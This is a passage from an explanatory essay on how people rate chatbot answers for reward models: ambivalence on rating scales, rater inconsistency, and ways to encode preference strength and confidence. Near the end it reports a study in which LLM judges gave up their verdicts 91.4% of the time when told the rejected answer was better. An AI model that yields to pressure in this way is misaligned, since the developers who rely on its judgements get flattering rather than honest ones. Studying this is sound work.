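Stapels and Eyssel's experiment on robots and staplers makes a more direct comparison with a single scale, because the same people used both methods. The two came out level on the bipolar scale, as expected, because the researchers had picked the words for their equal scores in a pilot with 39 other people. They differed on the other measures. On the later index, computed from two nine-step ratings, robots scored 4.31 and staplers 2.34. The gap in felt conflict was wider, at 2.7 points against 2.0 on the index, and much more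 consistent across people (an effect size of 1.41 against 0.50). Participants also found robots more exciting, by 6.24 to 3.53. The researchers count this as a consequence of ambivalence, but people with no doubts about robots would also find them more exciting than staplers.

The experiment used only two words and a narrow sample, so it shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of how often. The largest of these studies, *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* (Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea. It collected ratings of photographs of 796 objects, most of them food, from 3,232 people, mainly in the United States and Germany. Each picture got at least 20 ratings on every question. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how negative or positive the object was overall, then how positive it was regardless of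 its negative aspects, then how negative it was regardless of its positive aspects, and finally how conflicted they felt.

For their main test, the researchers chose four kinds of food that earlier work had classed as one-sided (fruit), neutral (bread and other carbohydrates) or ambivalent (sweets and meat). The averages were as follows.

| | Overall rating | Positive | Negative | Later index | Felt conflict |
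|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 71 | 78 | 26 | −11.9 | 19 |
| Bread etc. | 66 | 73 | 31 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Sweets | 66 | 74 | 40 | 10.0 | 34 |
| Meat | 39 | 49 | 60 | 6.5 | 43 |

Bread and sweets had nearly identical overall ratings, and people were equally positive about them. But people were more negative about sweets and felt more conflicted. The overall rating evidently reflected what people liked about the food but not their reservations. Hahn and her colleagues then tested how well a statistical model could guess a picture's category. Using the overall rating alone, the model correctly identified none of the bread pictures and 47% of the sweets. Adding the index raised these figures to 35% and 73%, though accuracy for meat fell slightly, from 90% to 84%.

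Both foods scored well above the midpoint of 50. This matters for AI feedback. Asking a follow-up question only when a rater enters a 3 would save effort and catch Piotr, but it would miss a rater who gives the ibuprofen reply a 4 because its warmth outweighs a serious worry about the advice.

The bread pictures also show why an index on its own can mislead. Hahn and her colleagues read values around zero as neutral, and bread scored 0.4. But people rated its positive side 73 and its negative side 31, so most of them like bread rather than feeling indifferent to it. The index is near zero only because the average rating and the gap between the two ratings happened to be about the same size.

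The researchers expected meat to get about the same overall rating as bread, but it came out 27 points lower. Most people leaned clearly for or against meat, but because they leaned different ways, its average positive and negative ratings were close, at 49 and 60. The later index would be about 43 if computed from those averages, but the published figure is 6.5. The two can differ so much only if the researchers computed the index for each person first, which implies that the typical person's two ratings for a meat picture were about 48 points apart. The sample included 461 vegetarians and vegans, which probably explains some of the disagreement. People still reported more conflict about meat than about any other food, so they were conflicted individually as well as disagreeing with each other. A developer who averaged raters' good and bad scores before computing an index would overstate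 ambivalence, as the figure of 43 does here.

### Whether good and bad are really separate

Souders and Yu describe the question of whether positive and negative evaluation are separate as unresolved after more than sixty years. Some argue that good and bad are two directions on one dimension, like north and south, and only appear independent because of how researchers measure them.

Much of the evidence for independence consists of weak correlations between positive and negative ratings. But the correlation can fall well short of −1 even if liking is a single dimension. Suppose five people stand at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on that dimension. Their truthful answers would be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 when asked how much they like something, and 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 when asked how much they dislike it. The correlation between these answers is −0.56. It is weaker than −1 because three of the five people say they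 don't like the thing at all, although one of them is neutral and another detests it. With a bell-shaped spread of opinion, the correlation would be about −0.47.

Souders and Yu report that satisfaction and dissatisfaction correlated at −0.48 among 214 users of a technology, and they count this in favour of treating the two as separate. But a single dimension would produce almost exactly that correlation. They also report that a statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the answers better than a model with two. This is weak evidence for a single dimension, because the published fit statistics suggest that the two models did not cover the same set of questions.

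Their better argument is that adding the separate scores to the single overall rating explained 5 percentage points more of the variation in whether people meant to keep using the technology. Any extra questions would probably bring some gain, because more answers average out more error. Still, a gain is useful to a developer who cares about what users do next, whatever causes it.

People's habits in using scales can also make good and bad look independent. Someone who tends to agree with statements or favours high numbers will give high scores on both sides, which pushes the correlation upwards. Stapels and Eyssel cite a questionnaire about robots in which positive and negative attitudes correlated at +0.21 among 1,146 Japanese and European respondents. It seems likelier that some respondents agreed with nearly everything than that people who like robots more also dislike them more.

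Pierce, Harp and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli*. They showed people faces, scenes and words, half of them clearly pleasant or unpleasant and half ambiguous, such as a surprised face or the word "retreat". Participants first sorted each item as positive or negative, with no other option. They then went through all 144 items again to rate how positive each was from 1 to 5, and a third time to rate how negative, with two seconds per answer. For the ambiguous items, people's average positive and average negative ratings correlated at −0.28. Each average covers dozens of items, so random slips should mostly have cancelled out, but habits such as favouring high numbers would not have.

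Correlations cannot settle the question, so it is more useful to ask how often someone gives high ratings on both sides. The psychologists Zhao and Tay, who defend the single dimension, point out that it allows for moderate ratings on both sides, since someone near the middle is close to the mild statements in either direction. Strong ratings on both sides are much harder for them to explain. Pierce and her colleagues took the lower of the two ratings that each person gave to each item, which is half of Kaplan's index. The average was 1.52 for clearly pleasant items, 1.53 for clearly unpleasant ones, and 1.97 for ambiguous ones. The increase is too large to be chance, but 2 out of 5 is still a weak rating, and ratings like Piotr's must have been rare. The study is therefore consistent with most people leaning one way about an ambiguous face and giving a little weight to the other side.

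The strongest evidence that ambivalence and indifference differ comes from a method that doesn't use rating scales. In *The path of ambivalence* (Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2015), participants classed topics as positive or negative by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two buttons at the top. With topics that people have mixed feelings about, the cursor bent towards the button they did not choose, and they took longer to decide. A person near the middle of a single dimension would presumably hesitate too, so this alone doesn't refute the bipolar view. However, Hahn and her colleagues cite a later, related study by Schneider and Mattes (2021), in which people responded faster to ambivalent topics than to neutral ones. There would be no reason for this difference if both kinds of topic sat at the same point on one line.

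This dispute matters less for rating AI answers than it might seem. A bipolar theorist can agree that a meal was delicious and late, because the food and the delivery are different things. The tone and the advice in the ibuprofen reply can be rated separately in the same way. The dispute does affect how to interpret the data. A weak correlation between good and bad ratings would not prove that raters are torn, and modest scores on both may just reflect a view near the middle.

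### The price of the second question

Pierce and her colleagues also found signs that some people may have misunderstood the scale when rating good and bad in turn. Before analysing the separate ratings, they removed anyone whose average for the clearly pleasant or unpleasant items was more than two standard deviations from the group's. This excluded 25 of 100 people in their first study and 48 of 508 in their second, which is a lot of data to pay for and discard. The number excluded depends heavily on the limit. In the first study, a limit of three standard deviations would have removed only one person, and a limit of one would have removed 59. The main results held at all three limits.

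Part of the difficulty may be that a high number means something bad on one of the two scales. Raters who are used to giving good answers a 5 can easily do the same when asked how bad an answer is. The grid partly avoids this because raters pick a position instead of a number, but it takes some explaining.

Rating the good and the bad separately also takes more time. Hahn and her colleagues cut the number of pictures each unpaid volunteer rated from five to three because the task took too long, though the volunteers were answering about a dozen questions per picture, not just two. Souders and Yu accept that a single bipolar scale is enough when views are stable and clearly one-sided, or when all that matters is whether people are satisfied. Few raters will have mixed feelings about a chatbot's answer to an arithmetic question. The extra question is more likely to be worth the time for medical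 advice, emotional support and contested topics, where a reply can easily be good in one way and bad in another.

### Why scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are something else

Many AI developers collect several scores for each answer, so they may feel that they already rate the good and the bad separately. The raters for HelpSteer2, a dataset that Wang and colleagues later extended with comparisons, scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. In BeaverTails, a dataset that Ji and colleagues released in 2023, human raters ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For UltraFeedback, also from 2023, the language model GPT-4 scored answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

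These scores show which qualities an answer has, and they are more useful than good and bad ratings for deciding what to fix. But each is still a single scale, and its middle score is still ambiguous. Suppose the ibuprofen reply explains correctly how the drug reduces inflammation but is wrong about how long the man can take it. One rater may give it 3 for correctness by averaging a 5 and a 1, while another may give it 3 because the whole reply seems vaguely right.

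Some of the scales also don't measure how good or bad a response is. A rater who wanted a thorough answer may give a high verbosity score as praise, while a rater in a hurry may give the same score as a complaint. One rater may even mean both, if they found the detail reassuring but the length tiresome.

The larger gap is that a list of qualities doesn't show how much each one matters to the rater. A pharmacist who doesn't care about tone in a medical answer and thinks the reply is simply bad could give the same scores as Piotr, 5 for tone and 1 for advice. A developer who computed an ambivalence index from these scores would class both raters as torn. If the form also asked how good and how bad the reply is as a whole, Piotr would answer 5 for good and 5 for bad, and the pharmacist something like 1 and 5. The developer would learn from Piotr that the tone is worth keeping, and from the pharmacist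 that a kind tone doesn't make up for the advice for some readers.

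## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Asking Hamid to rate the good and the bad separately doesn't show whether he means either rating, since he can make up two numbers as easily as one. A developer could check by showing him the ibuprofen reply again a week later, once he has forgotten his first ratings. If he held a view, he should enter roughly the same numbers.

### Held and invented answers

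The political scientist Philip Converse made this test famous in 1964 by comparing the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that on several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be giving random answers, known as non-attitudes.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in 1995, in which people have some basis for a preference but construct it when asked. They may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. They also choose differently depending on whether a doctor describes the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

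A single rating looks the same whether the rater already held a preference, constructed one when asked, or invented an answer, but a second rating can help to separate these cases. A rater who already held a preference should give the same answer whenever and however someone asks. A rater who constructed one should repeat it if the same considerations come to mind, and a rater who invented an answer should repeat it only by luck. Ghafouri and colleagues list four ways a developer can check: repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's scores on related items.

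Asking for a second rating would not distinguish all five raters who gave the ibuprofen reply a 3. Joan, Odile and Ruth would probably give it a 3 again, while Hamid and Piotr might change their ratings. The lay readers who trusted inaccurate medical answers could well give the reply a 5 both times, so a consistent rating can still be wrong.

### Near-repeats in two datasets

Preference datasets seldom show a rater the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for near-repeats. In one, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts to chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The other, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains Americans' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are.

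The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs that the same rater had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

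Both counts include cases where a sensible rater would give different scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, nearly always to the same prompt, and may have thought one was better. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs. That figure probably comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs described in the appendix, where the overall rate was 54.9%. A pool of that size must consist largely of different answers to the same prompt.

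The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four one prompt was clearly more harmful. In about 106 cases a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should, yet these appear to be counted as inconsistent in the figure of 240. The same paper gives a stricter and more informative count of 78 cases, or 11.6%. It includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and, in the other four pairs, cases where a rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

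In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to surface wording. A 100-point difference is hard to defend, but raters as a group also found the first request worse, with an average score of 79.6 against 64.7. Some may have read the first as sabotage and the second as a request from an operator in a hurry.

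Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app make a cleaner test because their average ratings were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Raters were least consistent where the harm was debatable, as people with real but mixed views would also be.

### The 44 identical repeats

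Ghafouri and colleagues then looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases in which the rater, prompt, answer and model were all the same. The scores in these cases were 15 to 90 points apart, with an average gap of 35. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought caused the difference.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
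| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The researchers acknowledge that these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also sorted the cases partly by content. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such an exchange, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 on matters of opinion, values or set tasks. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but their method makes it almost inevitable. They also accept that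 a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

The 44 also probably weren't all repeats over time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater saw two answers from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes writes the same text twice. Several of the 44 prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as an objection that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. Few people would type that word for word on two occasions. These raters probably saw both copies at once, in which case the 22-point gap doesn't show a change of mind. They may have felt they ought to tell the two answers apart. The "Hello" case has three ratings, so it must have involved at least two separate turns.

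Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which is hard to hit by chance on a slider with no visible numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may have left it there. The 50 for "Hello" would then be a skipped question rather than an opinion, much like Hamid's 3.

### Removing inconsistent raters

The paper's most striking claim is that removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The filter behind this figure doesn't use repeated items. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and computed a ratio for each rater and theme:

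inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But suppose a theme contains five prompts about cruelty to animals, from a vet's question to a request for graphic torture. A rater who gives all five a 90 has a variance of 0, so the ratio is 0 and the rater looks perfectly consistent. A rater who reads each prompt and gives 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 will have a high ratio, even if they would give the same scores again next month. The filter can therefore remove raters for scoring different prompts differently.

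This may partly explain why the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all raters, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, so averaging many ratings won't cancel it out. It is just as possible that some raters condemn anything on an alarming topic while others judge case by case. Filtering out the second group as inconsistent would then raise the harm scores by excluding a point of view. The researchers found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's ratio, so the filter probably doesn't target a social group, but it could still remove the more tolerant raters.

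The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% looks like the two counts added together (28 of 150). If so, filtering out the less consistent raters would flip about 11% of verdicts. Some of those flips would happen even without filtering, because small panels often split differently on borderline prompts.

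One objection to the paper's wider argument is that the raters were merely inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content, and persisted among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear items. This rules out raters who never paid attention, but a competent rater could still have stopped reading carefully by the fourth greeting. Greetings and other small talk make up 18 of the 44 cases.

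The other objection is that richer statistical models, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability setting for each rater, could account for the noise. The researchers reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. They say a developer should exclude a non-attitude but reword the question behind a constructed preference. This is a good reply, because a noise setting can reduce a rater's influence without showing what went wrong. They also argue that the noise leans towards permissiveness, but this point is weaker, since a model can include a setting for how strict each rater is. The researchers say it is still an open question whether any of this filtering or weighting produces a better reward model.

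### Repeats that researchers planned

Studies that plan repeat ratings from the start give more reliable rates of self-agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The task should have been easier than most rating work, because the questions were their own and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

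Pure guessing would give about 50%, or somewhat less because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Two different patterns could produce 68%. Perhaps 36% of the choices were firm and the other 64% were coin flips, half of which would match by luck (0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68). Or perhaps every participant leaned towards one answer and picked it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The first is close to Converse's account and the second to Slovic's. A third showing would not distinguish them, since both predict the same choice all three times in 52% of cases. With four showings the predictions are 44% and 41%, so a developer would need a great many repeats to tell which is right.

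The difference matters for training because most of the labels are worthless in the first case, while every label carries some information in the second. The Bradley–Terry model is designed for this second kind of wavering. A reward model could even predict such raters' choices better than their own earlier choices do. If it always picked the response they leaned towards, it would be right 80% of the time, whereas their choice the second time matches their first only 68% of the time.

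Participants who had called one answer "much better" stuck to it in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". A real difference is plausible, but with so few cases the gap could be chance. The researchers then kept only the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one answer.

A larger experiment also found that people waver most on close decisions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Six of the choices appeared twice in each session, with the patients and their details in a new order. Depending on the choice, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin would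 do so about 34% of the time over six showings, rather than 50%, because their usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. People were least consistent on choices where several considerations favoured each patient, and those who took longer over these choices changed their answers slightly more often. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study with ten sessions, also found that people changed their answers more when a choice seemed difficult.

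These results support Ghafouri and colleagues' reply about inattention better than their own data do, because careless people probably would not take longer. They also suggest that some instability comes from ambivalence. A person who sees four good reasons on each side is in much the same position as Piotr.

When Keswani and colleagues trained a small model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least consistent answers than for the group with the most consistent. Not every change was a mistake, however. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from those that reflect clearer priorities, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

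The format of the question can change a rater's answer even within minutes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM raters back after two years to talk to four chatbots at once, then score and rank them. Raters gave the highest score and the first rank to the same chatbot in 68.8% of trials, where chance would give 25%. Their general wishes seemed much steadier, as 92.0% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words and 46.8% edited the text when they had the option.

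These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are in general. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) includes answers that 200 people gave twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, but to only 58% of personality questions. Their overall scores for personality traits, which combine several questions each, still correlated at 0.88. The scores would not be this stable if people had made up their answers. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a rater has no view, and several ratings from one person can be reliable together even when each one varies.

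### Close calls and the reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were switched. Fifty paid raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. In 91% of the 200 cases they didn't object, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

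The raters may still have had preferences. The page no longer displayed the two answers together, so a rater could have mildly preferred one of two similar texts without remembering which. Some explanations fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap at some point. But the result suggests that asking raters to justify their choices would miss many unstable ones, even if it is cheaper than repeating items.

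Wu also measured how unstable labels affect reward models by reversing some labels in a public Anthropic preference dataset before training two models of different sizes. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in score left most of the signal intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it.

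That last result is worrying because people waver most on close calls, but it overstates the danger. Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, which teaches the model the opposite of what raters wanted. Raters who are guessing would still get about half of those labels right, so guessing mostly weakens the signal rather than reversing it.

Replacing people with an LLM judge, a language model that does the rating, might not remove the problem. Wu told thirteen such models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, and the median model switched its choice in 91.4% of cases. A developer who looked only at accuracy on new comparisons would probably not notice unstable labels, whether they came from people or LLM judges. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets do not reliably record which rater gave which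 label, so many developers could not check old data either. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat.

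## Recording how strong or how sure a preference is

Developers can afford to repeat only a few percent of items, so most comparisons are judged only once. For the rest, they could ask raters to report, with each choice, how much better the chosen response is or how sure they are of the choice. Strength and certainty are different quantities, but rating forms rarely have a separate field for each.

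Suppose the chatbot writes some new replies to the man with the sore back. Joan compares two that tell him to stop taking ibuprofen and speak to a pharmacist. One also suggests a heat pad, and she is certain that it is slightly better. Ruth compares the original, kind reply with a blunt one that tells him to stop at once. The blunt reply is much better if the two drugs are dangerous together, but much worse if they are safe, because it frightens him for nothing. She thinks danger is a little more likely, so she picks the blunt reply. On a form with the options "slightly better", "better" and "much better", she might choose "much better", because that is how much better the reply is if she is right. She might instead choose "slightly better" because she is unsure, and then her answer would be the same as Joan's.

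A plain choice between A and B merges the two quantities completely. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale q, which is larger for prompts where judgements are less reliable:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) / q))

If two answers differ in score by 1 and q, the noise in raters' judgments, is 1, a rater picks the higher-scored answer with probability 0.73. The probability is the same if the difference and q are both 3. A developer therefore cannot distinguish a small difference that raters see clearly from a large one that they see poorly by collecting more votes on those two answers.

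### Grades as margins and as weights

The commonest way to record more than a choice is a graded comparison. Developers who keep the grades for training have two main ways to use them. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here σ(x) is the Bradley–Terry curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). In an example from Lambert, a rater scores one answer 5 and another 2, so the margin m is 3. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the loss with the margin is 2.13. That second loss falls to 0.31 only when the model's gap reaches 4 points.

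The alternative is to multiply the ordinary loss by the grade, so that a "much better" rating (grade 3) counts as much as three raters making the same choice. If seven raters find A much better and three find B slightly better (grade 1), the weighted vote is 21 to 3 instead of 7 to 3, and the best-fitting score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.95.

So a grade that sets the margin represents the size of a difference, while one that sets the weight represents an amount of evidence, which is closer to how sure the rater is. Neither method suits Ruth, because if she chooses "much better", her near-guess gets the largest margin or weight, while Joan's certain judgement gets the smallest.

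Weighting has worked somewhat better than the margin in practice. Wang and colleagues tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The weighted loss reached 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary loss, and also beat the margin. A model trained on pointwise helpfulness ratings did about as well (93.0%), and training on the ratings first and then the weighted comparisons reached 93.7%. These gains are small, and scores were already close to the maximum. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

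Someone also has to decide what number each grade is worth. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adapts an earlier scheme that gives "slightly better", "better" and "much better" weights of 1, 3 and 10. The language model GPT-4o assigned those grades, but "much better" doesn't necessarily mean ten times as strong a preference as "slightly better". Raters also differ in what they call slight. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding numbers by having raters judge which of two preferences is stronger. The score difference for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. In their main test, a small language model trained this way predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points better than the nearest alternative, even though one alternative was given the exact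 score differences as margins. But the researchers derived their labels from scores given by language models. Human raters would have to keep four answers in mind, which they may well find harder than choosing a grade.

### Sliders

In robotics, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used a slider to record how strong a preference was in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. People compared two paths that a robot could take, for example when serving a drink. Each end of the slider meant a strong preference for one of the paths, and the middle meant no preference. The robot scored each path as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other objects, and had to learn the person's weights. Choosing one path rules out the weights that would rank the other path higher. A slider position, if it were exact, would also rule out weights that give the right order but the wrong difference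 between the scores.

People use sliders differently, so the researchers gave each person a saturation point, the score difference at which that person pushes the slider to the end. Suppose the largest possible difference is 10. Someone with a saturation point of 7 will mark a difference of 3.5 halfway along, while someone with a saturation point of 10 will mark it about a third of the way. The robot estimated each person's saturation point together with the weights. In a driving simulation and two studies with a real robot, it learned more from sliders than from plain choices.

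This method depends on one person answering many questions about the same features, whereas chatbot developers usually pool the answers of many raters. It also has no way to record that a person is unsure. It assumes random error of the same size in every answer, so it treats a slider left in the middle as evidence that the two paths are about equally good. If Ruth left it there because she couldn't tell which was better, the robot would wrongly learn that she found them about equal. Chatbot researchers have since used sliders to score single responses, as in PRISM.

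### Probabilities from each rater

A developer can record doubt directly by asking raters for a probability. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) did this for 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten categories such as frog and truck. The 248 paid raters named the most probable category and gave its probability, could add a second, and ticked any categories that the picture definitely did not show. The researchers turned each response into a soft label, a probability for every category, and trained image classifiers to match it.

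Ordinary labels can hide doubt that everyone shares. If fifty raters are each 51% sure that a blurred shape is a truck, all fifty will label it a truck, and the label will look certain. Soft labels record each rater's probabilities instead. With soft labels from about six raters per picture, classifiers did about as well as with ordinary labels from about 51. But the soft labels took more time in total, because each took a median of 32 seconds and an ordinary one about 1.8, which comes to 192 seconds per picture against 92. Collecting the probabilities may not have justified much of that time. When the researchers ignored them and split the label evenly between the two categories a rater had named, the classifiers did only slightly worse, by less than the margin of error, and the estimated time fell to 77 seconds per picture.

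The same idea works for comparisons. If a rater gives probability p that A is better, and d is the difference r_A − r_B, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is smallest when the difference d equals log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability p of 50% gives a difference of 0, and more confidence gives a larger one. The loss therefore treats a surer preference as a stronger one, which is the reverse of the mistake that weighting by grade makes. The table shows what happens if Joan is 95% sure of her slight preference, Ruth is 60% sure of her large one, and the grades run from 1 to 3.

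| | Margin or weight from the grade | Score difference from the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Joan: slightly better, 95% sure | 1 | 2.94 |
| Ruth: much better, 60% sure | 3 | 0.41 |

A developer who collected both answers could use the strength grade to set the margin and the confidence rating to set the weight. Joan's comparison would then push for a small difference in scores with nearly full weight, while Ruth's would push for a large difference with very little weight.

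That would help only if raters' confidence is informative. A rater is calibrated if about 70% of the answers they call 70% likely are right. Collins and her colleagues don't claim that their raters were calibrated, and they warn that 50% may mean different things to different people. On pictures that the researchers mostly picked for being hard, raters' first choice matched the official category about 84% of the time, and one of their top two choices did 92% of the time. The uncertainty in the soft labels correlated at about 0.60 with how much the earlier 51 raters had disagreed, so the probabilities were at least a fair guide to which pictures were difficult.

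The lay readers of medical answers described earlier did far worse, since their confidence did not predict whether they were right. The task probably explains the difference, because anyone can see that a photograph is blurred, but noticing that a reply about ibuprofen omits the risk to the kidneys takes some knowledge of pharmacology. Confidence questions are therefore likely to work worst on answers that take expertise to judge, which is where developers most need them.

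### Response time and ResponseRank

Grades, sliders and probabilities all take extra effort from raters, but a rating platform can record how long each choice takes without asking them to do anything more. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In the standard account, the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the difference between the options is larger. But a slow answer may also come from a slow reader, a long text or a tired rater, and a rater who clicks through just to finish would appear to have very strong preferences.

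*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is a training method that tries to use unreliable signs of preference strength without taking their size literally. These signs can be response time, a stated grade or the agreement among several raters.

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the sign means roughly the same thing. For response time, a group contains one rater's comparisons of texts of similar length, with lengths divided into eight bands.
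2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example from the fastest choice to the slowest. Large groups are split into smaller rankings.
3. Add an artificial last item with a fixed strength of 0.
4. Train the reward model so that its score differences, winner minus loser, reproduce this order.

The loss in the last step comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the chance of picking an item next is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the items left, where s is the item's strength. Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model gives the stronger one a score difference of 2 and the weaker one a difference of 1. These differences are the strengths, and an extra item with strength 0 is ranked last. The chance of picking the stronger comparison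 first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and the chance of then picking the weaker one ahead of the zero item is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. The probability of the whole ranking is therefore 0.49. If the reward model swapped the two differences, the probability would be 0.22 and the loss about twice as large. The zero item pushes the reward model to score winners above losers, and a group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

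The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices and response times, with a different speed for each group. In the version without random error, the method predicted new choices with 82.1% accuracy, against 77.7% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Without the grouping, accuracy fell to 73.3%, so using raw response times from people of different speeds gave worse predictions than using no response times.

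The main test used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each with four ratings from a pool of 227 raters. The researchers trained each reward model on one rating per pair, repeated every experiment 30 times, and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Sign used to rank the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |
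| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry model) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
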